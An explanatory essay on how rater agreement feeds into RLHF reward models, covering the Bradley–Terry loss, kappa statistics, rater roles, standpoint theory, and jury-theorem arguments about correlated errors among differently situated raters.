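# Agreement among raters from different backgrounds as a training target for reward models

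## How do human judgements become a reward model, and where does agreement enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their responses. Developers rely on it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a condolence letter has the right tone. People called raters compare responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response, including those no person has read. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

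Raters often disagree, and developers have mostly treated agreement as a sign of quality. A natural extension is to give agreement more weight when the raters who agree have little else in common. Raters are *differently situated* when their social position, experience, information or values differ in ways that could affect their judgement. A nurse in Lagos and a retired engineer in Ohio are differently situated on a question about paying for health care, but probably not on one about long division.

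### From choices to scores

Much later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI researchers turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts. The last step involved no human judgement. The language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers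 more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Each rater gives the reward model only a comparison between responses, both of which may be wrong. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative shown.

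To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a 2026 course, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability that a rater chooses one response over the other depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. In training, the choices are known, and the developers look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If seven of ten raters choose A over B, the best-fitting probability is 70%, which corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. A nine-to-one split gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.2.

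Now suppose all ten choose A. The best-fitting probability is 1, which no finite gap produces. The training loss for a choice of A is −ln P(A preferred to B). This is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Developers limit the gap through regularisation, which is anything they do to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. For example, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) typically trained for only a single pass through the data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic.

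The standard loss therefore already treats agreement among raters as strength of preference. The more lopsided the vote between two responses, the wider the gap between their reward scores, and the more reward the language model gains by writing the favoured kind of response. Training on agreement across groups would change whose agreement counts and by how much.

The gap measures strength of preference only under certain assumptions about raters, though. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set that yields the formula. Each response has a true score. Each rater perceives that score plus a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's bias towards A and towards B is an independent random draw from one fixed, bell-shaped distribution. Under these assumptions, a seven-to-three split means that A is somewhat better and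 that three raters had biases large enough to hide this. But seven people who mildly like A and three who strongly object to it on religious grounds would produce the same split and the same 0.85. The independence assumption also matters a great deal, because raters with a common bias will err together and their errors will look like a strong preference.

A pair rarely gets ten raters. Sun and colleagues point out that in RLHF data a given response is usually compared with only one other response, once. The reward model therefore has to learn how raters split from similar pairs. For example, if raters facing many similar pairs choose the more cautious answer 70% of the time, the reward gap between cautious and bold answers will settle near 0.85, even though no pair had two raters.

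When developers do collect several ratings of a pair, they often reduce them to one label. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Its official labels come from a majority vote, so a three-to-one vote and a four-to-nothing vote yield the same label. A developer who trains on these labels discards the information about agreement that the Bradley–Terry model could have used.

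### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. It needs a correction, because two people tossing coins between A and B would agree half the time. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Take two raters who each choose A half the time and who agree on 70% of items. By chance they would both say A on a quarter of items and both say B on another quarter, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. They have covered 40% of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

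When one answer dominates, kappa can be zero even if raters agree on almost every item. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test items; one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was zero because someone who accepted every pair without looking would have matched the other rater just as often. The two clearly agreed about the ordinary items, but their agreement gives no information about the exceptions, which were the reason for checking.

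In the early RLHF datasets, raw agreement mostly fell between 63% and 73%. Bai and colleagues found about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and called it poor. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% among the contractors who produced their training data, and cite 73% among researchers on an earlier summarization project. If raters choose each side equally often, those percentages correspond to kappas of roughly 0.26 to 0.46. Some of the disagreement came from asking for a single overall preference, because people who agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer can still differ about which matters more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when giving one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about the two separately.

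Newer agreement figures vary with the task and show no clear rise. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement between human raters on 300 samples. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels; all three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all differed on 8%. On average, two raters therefore agreed on 57% of items, compared with 25% for random guessing, which gives about 0.42 after the same correction for chance.

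The highest agreement raters could reach is probably well short of 100%, because people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 58.6% where the first choice had been only a slight preference. Ten people is a small sample, but random error alone could explain a rate of 68%. Suppose each person has a stable preference on every pair and reports it correctly 80% of the time, with errors that are independent from one occasion to the next. The chance of two matching answers is then 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Two different people with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time. Agreement in the high sixties is therefore compatible with raters who differ only in their errors, and a low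 agreement rate alone is weak evidence that raters' backgrounds lead them to judge differently.

### Where developers use agreement

Developers use agreement at four points: when they choose raters, check the raters' work, discard data, and set the label or weight of each remaining item.

Building a reward model from human judgements starts with choosing the raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who did well on a screening test, which scored them partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels. Yet a second group, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another more often than the screened group did, at 77.3%. Bai and colleagues did not select for agreement. They kept people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of vetting. Who is included can change the majority's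 verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were highly inconsistent, and the majority's view of whether something was harmful flipped on 18.6% of prompts.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common ways to check raters' work: comparing their labels with "gold" labels written by the developers, and measuring how much the raters agree with each other. Coyne, a philosopher, complains that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

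Some datasets then drop samples on which raters disagree too much. *Omni-Reward* (2025), whose raters were a small group of PhD students, dropped 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach a consensus. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a more elaborate procedure for both filtering and labelling. Three to five raters judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The procedure keeps the three ratings closest together, discards the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise uses their average, rounded to a whole number, as the label.

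Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The procedure keeps the first three ratings, averages them to 1.67 and records +2, which means the second response is better. The label does not show that one of the five raters thought the first response was much better.

Such trimming also changes what a reported kappa means. Wang and colleagues report 0.890, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and attribute it partly to the removal of outlying ratings and contested items. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that, for the predecessor dataset, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial ratings to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three closest raters and the vendor put each rating through at least two human reviews. A kappa computed after filtering measures agreement only among the remaining raters. Nothing of value is lost if the excluded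 raters were careless, but if they shared a background that the majority lacked, the filter has removed their point of view, and the high kappa will make the result look more trustworthy.

### Human and AI raters

Agreement also depends on the raters' *shared pipeline*, meaning what they have in common by design. Human raters share the same recruitment, screening, instructions, candidate responses and tools. The more than 6,400 people who rated responses for Wang and colleagues came from 77 countries and regions but worked from common guidelines. AI raters also share training data, since different models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output.

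AI raters matter because AI feedback has become the default, according to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same 2026 course. This is largely because it is cheaper. A human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI data they use.

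The reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA model, was trained on 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 50,000 came from the two HelpSteer datasets. The researchers generated further pairs by having a stronger model write a deliberately bad response and a weaker model write a good one. No rater chose between responses in the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The developers produced safe and unsafe answers to harmful prompts and treated the safe ones as preferred and the unsafe ones as rejected. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward comes from a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring them. It was trained to do this on human preference data mixed with synthetic safety examples.

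*Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels and used an existing reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) family. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used AI models to label data, guided by human-verified examples. Human choices are therefore several steps removed from the score used to train the final model.

AI raters also agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP*, agreement between AI raters was consistently above 90%, compared with nearly 80% for human raters on the same task. Lambert reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The AI raters' high agreement is consistent with low noise, but it doesn't show whether their bias is high, because a bias shared by all the models would also raise agreement.

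## What is the raters' agreement supposed to be evidence of?

The value of agreement among raters depends on the *target of the judgement*, which is what the developer wants to learn about from a rating, such as a fact, a community's standards or a population's preferences. A company that wants its chatbot to keep to a house style may train raters to share the company's taste, so a bias common to all of them is intended. If the same company wants to know whether the chatbot's medical advice is correct, a shared bias is a defect, because raters who make the same mistakes can agree on a wrong answer.

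### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In *extension*, they judge cases that the designers have no time for, answering as they think the designers would, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. In *evidence*, raters know something that the designers don't, and it would be irrational for the designers to ignore it. In *authority*, raters settle a question on behalf of the public, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Coyne likens a panel of this kind to a "mini-legislature". It has an authority that a lone rater lacks because it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has consented to be bound by the result.

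A rater's judgment can give the designers evidence about the world or about what people think of it. Suppose a user with diabetes asks a chatbot whether to fast during Ramadan, and raters choose between two replies. The safety of a reply's advice on insulin is a matter of fact. Whether its remarks on religious duty are respectful depends on what Muslims think of them. How warm or clinical it should sound is largely the company's choice. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about whether a chatbot should ever urge someone to put health before a religious obligation, and Coyne would have a representative panel decide such questions when the stakes are high. A rater who reports only that the first reply is better has answered all four questions at once. Coyne mainly recommends separating them, and recruiting raters and combining their answers differently for each.

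The table sets out what follows for agreement, mostly on Coyne's account.

| Purpose of the rating | What agreement shows | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Raters have learned the designers' standard | People who reproduce the designers' choices | Error, or unclear instructions |
| Evidence about a fact | Support for the answer, if raters err independently | People with relevant knowledge | Usually error, but sometimes one rater knows more |
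| Evidence about a community's views | The view is widespread | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The split is itself the finding |
| Authority | The decision has broad backing | A random, representative panel | A legitimate difference, which a fair voting rule must settle |

Coyne argues that kappa and similar measures of agreement make sense as quality checks only when raters are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts. If the question is what the community thinks of a joke, and seven of ten raters find it offensive, the answer is that 70% find it offensive. A developer who records only the majority's verdict, or drops the joke because raters disagreed, loses that information.

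Coyne thinks a single majority label is usually good enough for questions of fact, since the majority of many independent and fairly reliable raters is very likely to be right. This seems to overlook that disagreement about a fact can show how uncertain the answer is. *When Difference Makes A Difference* (Wylie 2006) describes philosopher John Beatty's study of a panel of Cold War scientists who had to set a maximum acceptable exposure to radiation. Their estimates varied widely, but they issued a joint report with a single answer, which left out the disagreement and the uncertainty behind it. Training on majority labels gives the same false impression of certainty.

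The target also determines whether the raters' different backgrounds make their agreement more useful. If the target is a fact, their agreement may count for more, because people with different backgrounds may be less likely to make the same mistake. If it is a community's opinion, agreement across groups shows that the opinion is widely shared. But a developer who rewards only such agreement no longer measures what the community thinks, since a view that 70% of people hold could score badly if one group mostly rejects it. For a panel with authority, requiring agreement across groups is a voting rule, like requiring a majority in every region as well as overall, and has to be justified by its fairness rather than its accuracy. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, their backgrounds matter only if they affect how easily the raters can apply the designers' standard.

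Raters often can't tell which role they have. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, while asking whether most people would find something offensive suggests evidence about a community. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not by whose standard. Coyne suspects that under instructions like these some raters answer for the company, some for the community and some for themselves, and that this partly explains the low agreement in RLHF datasets. This is plausible, but Coyne doesn't test it.

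AI raters don't fit neatly into the scheme. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against written principles. The designers choose those principles, which is a form of extension, but the model learns what a word like "harmful" means from its training text. Coyne treats the model's judgments as evidence in some sense, but leaves open whether they reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture.

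### Two early projects

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. To screen applicants, they marked a set of texts as sensitive or not, ranked some model responses, and looked for people who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time on both tasks. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with six as a rough pass mark. The researchers also set the raters' priorities, telling them to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

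For raters in this role, agreement shows that the selection and instructions worked. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the standard carried over between raters by splitting them into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors were therefore close to interchangeable, which is what a developer wants from extension. The result is weak evidence about anyone else's preferences, because the left-out raters had the same employer and instructions as the others.

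The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so their screening test asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive content in many areas, which meant looking for knowledge they lacked. But an applicant who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks on the rest of the test for disagreeing with them. Coyne counts this as a minor case of a self-defeating procedure.

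Anthropic's policy in the same year was nearly the opposite. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They kept the crowdworkers who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. Coyne reads this as the evidence role. If so, the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers was not a failure in itself, because a rater who always agrees with the researchers can't tell them anything new.

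It is less clear what these crowdworkers' judgments were evidence of. They were not much use as evidence of factual accuracy, because the researchers did not expect the workers to check claims closely and found that they often preferred responses with broken web links. The workers also didn't represent a community. The researchers had appealed to the wisdom of the crowd, but when they reviewed their workforce, they found that roughly 20 people, recruited in the US through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had produced about 80% of the data.

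There is some sign that pooling helped anyway. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. We would expect this if the crowdworkers sometimes disagreed with the researchers because of individual slips, which tend to cancel out when a model learns from many judgements. The Anthropic researchers left open how AI systems ought to behave, and did not treat their crowdworkers as having the authority to settle it. They suggested that an independent organisation, answerable to a wider set of people, might one day produce the data.

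Confusing these roles can mislead the public. A company might screen raters for agreement with its own staff and then announce that people from many countries approve of how its chatbot behaves, presenting its own judgement as theirs. Coyne calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for harm appear to shift from the developer to the raters.

### Diverse or representative?

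A pool of raters is *diverse* if its members differ in a wide range of relevant ways, and *representative* if its make-up roughly matches that of the population. The InstructGPT contractors were fairly diverse by nationality, but they weren't representative of any population. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and a sixth American.

Coyne recommends a representative pool for finding out what a community thinks, because the developer wants to know what proportion of people hold each view. A panel with authority must also be representative, since nobody elected it and it has no other claim to decide. For facts about harm, Coyne thinks diversity matters more than proportion, because different people notice different harms and one person may be enough to notice a given harm.

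These aims conflict in small panels. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 50 will contain one member on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. A developer who needs the group's knowledge would do better to recruit ten of its members. But if the developer then estimates public opinion by averaging all 50 votes without giving the group's votes less weight, the group will count for ten times its share.

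### When the dissenter knows more

The argument that different people notice different harms comes from *standpoint theory*, a body of work in feminist philosophy on how social position affects knowledge. Its central claim, as Wylie (2003) states it in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than the privileged do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. Wylie's main illustration is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. The rich white family she works for talks in front of her as if she weren't there, so she hears things that outsiders don't. She can check these against what other domestic workers know about the family. Her living also depends on reading her employers correctly, so she has had to become very good at it. As a result, she understands the crime better than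 the authorities investigating it.

A novel can show how such an advantage arises, but not how common it is. Wylie gives a real case, summarising a study by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests' products but had little part in the groups' decisions. Whole communities benefited when the groups found ways to use what the women knew.

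Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that the ordinary methods of science are too weak to expose an assumption that nearly the whole scientific community shares. If everyone makes the same assumption, nobody's results stand out. This weakness is worse in measures of agreement between raters, because a shared assumption raises kappa and makes the one rater who doesn't share it look unreliable.

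This leads to an objection to using agreement as a target at all. Suppose ten raters judge a response containing a phrase that might be a coded insult to a small religious group. Before anyone votes, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is. Nine of the raters have never come across the phrase and would call it harmless whether or not it is an insult, so their votes give no evidence either way. The tenth belongs to the group. She would object to the phrase 80% of the time if it were an insult and 5% of the time if it were not. She votes that it is harmful. Her vote is 16 times as likely if the phrase is an insult, which raises the chance that it is one from 5% to about 46%. A developer who goes by the majority will record the phrase as harmless, with 90% agreement.

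The example works only because the tenth rater knows more, and standpoint theorists do not claim that she must. In *Standpoint Theory*, Wylie and Sismondo report that critics accuse the theory of treating all members of an oppressed group as essentially alike and of crediting them with too much knowledge. Wylie rejects both ideas. Being oppressed does not automatically give anyone more knowledge, and the advantage covers only some matters. Workers in an export factory may know how managers extract more work from them but lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory there.

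Suppose instead that the tenth rater is no expert on such phrases, and would object to a real insult 20% of the time and to an innocent phrase 15% of the time. Her objection then raises the chance of an insult only from 5% to about 7%, and the developer can reasonably let the phrase pass.

A developer therefore has to find out whether the group does know more about the matter. Wylie wants this settled empirically, one problem at a time. This looks feasible for coded insults. The developer could mix in phrases with well-documented histories and see whether members of the group catch more of the real insults than outsiders do, without also objecting to more of the innocent phrases. Where the developer has no answers to check against, they have to argue from what members of the group have had the opportunity to learn. It may also be hard to guess in advance which groups to test. Miriam Solomon,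 another philosopher whose work Wylie introduced in 2006, calls diversity "a blunt instrument" and doubts that anyone can specify beforehand which differences between people will help.

Dissent can also start an inquiry that ends in agreement. Harding advises starting from the lives of marginalised people because they raise questions others would not think to ask. Anyone can then investigate those questions, and starting there does not guarantee an objective answer. If the tenth rater explains what the phrase means, the other nine can look it up, and a second vote might be unanimous. The ten votes would no longer be independent, but they would rest on something the raters had checked. This can't happen in a rating system that records only a click. Explanation also won't always work. Rebecca Kukla, also in Wylie's summary, argues that experience can train people to perceive things on grounds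 that others have no access to. If so, some well-founded dissent will never persuade outsiders.

The objection is also more damaging to majority voting than to agreement across groups. If a response counts as good only when every relevant group approves of it, the tenth rater's group can block the phrase, however small the group is. This rule protects her only if the developer has listed her group as relevant, and it gives the same power to groups whose objections are mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues suggested the more selective approach of giving extra weight to minority members when a text disproportionately affects them.

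### Agreeing on a winner

People can agree on which response is best and still think well of the others. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The researchers took recurring topics, such as religion, language and government, from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts, so as not to rely only on their own assumptions about what Malaysians disagree on. They had an AI model write prompts on these topics and generated three AI responses to each prompt. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each response as acceptable or not. The final data covered 107 prompts and 321 preference events, each consisting of one participant's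 verdicts on the three responses to one prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. For example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic reply about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two of them also accepted a reply that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the most popular response would discard the second one. Chua and colleagues call such responses hidden consensus.

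The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. So the 79% is about what we would expect from participants' general willingness to accept responses, and it doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence that they weren't accepting responses at random, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

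The instructions may have encouraged this willingness, because they told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many responses as they liked. The sample was also small and uneven. Of the 20 participants, 15 were women, and only one person was in each of the two oldest age bands. Chua and colleagues do not present the 79% as an estimate for Malaysia as a whole.

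In the study, participants who were free to accept several responses accepted more than one in 70% of preference events. Raters who must choose between two responses can't indicate that they find both acceptable. A reward model still scores the losing response, and an even split among raters gives the two responses equal scores. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between scores, so equal scores could mean that both responses are excellent or that both are terrible.

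Unanimous choices have the same problem. If ten raters from ten different backgrounds all prefer A to B, the reward model learns the same wide gap between their scores whether B is dangerous or is a good answer that is slightly less clear than A. Training then pushes the language model away from answers like B equally hard in both cases. A more varied panel won't help, because people from every background may prefer A while finding B acceptable. To find out whether B is acceptable, a developer has to ask raters about B on its own, as Chua and colleagues did.

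## Why would agreement between different people count for more?

The case for treating agreement as evidence is strongest when raters are judging a matter of fact. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers, A and B, when asked whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Exactly one is correct, and the developer starts with no idea which. Each rater picks the correct answer 70% of the time, whether it is A or B.

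### Three raters and a shared cue

One rater picks A. By Bayes' rule, this vote multiplies the odds that A is correct by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the vote if A is correct divided by its probability if A is wrong. The ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the odds go from even to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.70.

Two more raters pick A. If the three err independently, the chance of three votes for A is 0.7³ = 0.343 when A is correct and 0.3³ = 0.027 when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.343/0.027, or 12.7, and the probability that A is correct rises to 12.7/13.7, or 0.93.

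The raters' backgrounds are not an input to this calculation. They matter only because multiplying the three probabilities assumes that one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases one answer has a much more polished layout, and every rater picks it. The polished answer is correct 70% of the time, the same rate as an individual rater. In the remaining cases, the raters judge independently as before. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, so a developer who checked them one by one would not notice a difference.

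Three votes for A can now come from the cue or from independent judgement, and we have to add the two:

- if A is correct, 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.343 = 0.450;
- if A is wrong, 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.027 = 0.109.

The likelihood ratio falls from 12.7 to about 4.1, and the probability that A is correct falls from 0.93 to 0.81. Adding more raters who agree makes things worse:

| Raters, all choosing A | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared cue | Chance that the cue decided the vote |
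|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 54% |
| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 4,784 | 2.6 | 94% |
| 20 | about 23 million | 2.3 | over 99% |

Ten independent raters who are each right 70% of the time will all be right less than 3% of the time, and will almost never all be wrong. So when ten raters agree, they most likely all followed the cue, and their verdict is only as reliable as the cue. As the number of unanimous raters grows, the ratio falls towards 2.3, its value for a single rater.

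Suppose a fourth rater joins the three who chose A. She is also right 70% of the time, but she listens to the answers read aloud, so the layout can't affect her. If she picks A too, we can multiply the ratio of 4.1 by her own 2.3, which gives 9.6 and a probability of 0.91. If she saw the layout like the others, her choosing A would instead lower the ratio slightly, to 4.0. The listener is no more accurate than the other raters, and her agreement counts for more only because the layout could not have misled her.

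In this example, a divided vote can also be better evidence than a unanimous one. If ten raters split seven to three for A, the cue can't have decided the vote. The three dissenters cancel three of the seven, and the remaining four votes give a ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. That makes A 97% likely to be correct, against 72% after a ten-to-zero vote for A. The standard reward-model loss instead treats the unanimous vote as stronger evidence. The example is extreme, because real cues rarely sway everybody. If a cue usually left one rater in ten unaffected, a nine-to-one vote might also result from the cue.

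### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable majority decisions are. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then increases with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

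The argument requires raters' votes to be independent in a particular sense: once we know which answer is correct, one rater's vote gives no further information about another's. Good raters' votes will still be correlated overall because the raters are responding to the same fact, but this correlation is harmless. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of questions, rather than 50%, even if they have nothing else in common.

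Fixing the correct answer also deals with a less obvious source of correlation. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* (the book chapter, not the encyclopedia entry of the same title) that one answer is often easier to recognise as correct than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Their successes then correlate even if nothing but the defendant's guilt or innocence connects them. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem by treating the two possibilities separately. For the same reason, Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, require independence both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Raters who err independently when A is correct but together when A is wrong would meet only half of this requirement.

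Raters who never communicate can still make correlated errors. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes will still correlate if something influences them all. Such *common causes* include shared evidence, such as the same witness's testimony, shared concepts and methods, and conditions with no bearing on the question, such as heat or noise in the courtroom. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading or the room too hot, and so more likely that the other jurors got it wrong too. Raters who work alone on different continents also share common causes if they read the same candidate responses under the same instructions.

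We can try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed as well as the truth, but Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this undermines the other premise, that voters are more often right than wrong. Once we know what evidence all the jurors saw, and in what conditions, knowing one juror's vote may not help us predict another's. But suppose the evidence is security camera footage of a murderer who looks exactly like the innocent defendant. Jurors may be right most of the time across all trials, but in a trial like that one they will usually be wrong, and a bigger jury will be more likely to convict. The more facts we hold fixed to secure independence, the more often we will be looking at a case in which voters do worse than chance.

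Their revised theorem allows for such cases. It assumes that votes are independent given the truth and the circumstances of the decision, which include all the common causes of the votes. The voters' chance of being right may vary with the circumstances and sometimes fall below one half, but it must *tend* to exceed one half. This means that a chance of 0.7, for example, must be at least as common as a chance of 0.3, and likewise for any other two chances equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty unless voters are more likely to be right than wrong in all circumstances. The limit is the probability that the voters' chance of being right is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

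The shared layout fits this theorem. When the cue is absent (70% of the time), a huge panel's majority is almost certainly right. When the cue is present and points to the correct answer (21%), the panel is also right. In the remaining 9% of cases everyone is wrong, so the majority's reliability can never pass 91%. It rises from 76% with three raters to 86% with eleven. This is consistent with the falling value of unanimity in the table, because large panels are usually right but most of their correct verdicts come with some dissent.

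The effect of a cue also depends on whether it sways people separately or all at once. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability, independently of whether the others do. As the group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if this probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's own chance of being right. For p = 0.7, the limit is about 29%. If a quarter of the voters copy a leader who is wrong, 70% of the rest are still right, which makes 52.5% of all votes correct. A cue that sways each rater independently a quarter of the time would therefore almost never make a large majority wrong, while the layout, which decides 30% of cases for everyone at once, leaves a 9% error that adding raters cannot remove.

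### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Statisticians often use the *error correlation* ρ to measure how much two raters tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Two independent raters who are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong on 9% of items. In the example with the layout, they are both wrong on 15.3%, which is 6.3 percentage points more. If they were always wrong together, the excess would be 21 points, so ρ is 6.3/21 = 0.3.

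The correlation determines how much a developer gains by averaging several ratings. If each rating has an error variance of σ², the average of n ratings has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent ratings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the *effective number of raters*, which is how many independent raters would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

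When the correlation ρ is zero, a panel of n raters is worth n independent raters. Otherwise, that number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 independent raters.

Raters from different backgrounds are useful here if their errors correlate less. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.4 between raters from the same group and 0.1 between raters from different groups. Ten raters from one group are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.4), or 2.2 independent raters, because each has a correlation of 0.4 with the nine others. With two groups of five, each rater has a correlation of 0.4 with four others and 0.1 with five, so the panel is worth 10/(1 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1), or 3.2. Ten raters from ten groups are worth 5.3, while a hundred raters from one group would be worth only 2.5.

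The advantage depends on the low correlation between groups. If a shared pipeline raises it to 0.3, for example because everyone follows the same misleading instruction, most of the gain disappears:

| Panel of ten raters | Effective raters, between-group correlation 0.1 | Effective raters, between-group correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Two groups of five | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Five groups of two | 4.5 | 2.6 |
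| Ten groups of one | 5.3 | 2.7 |

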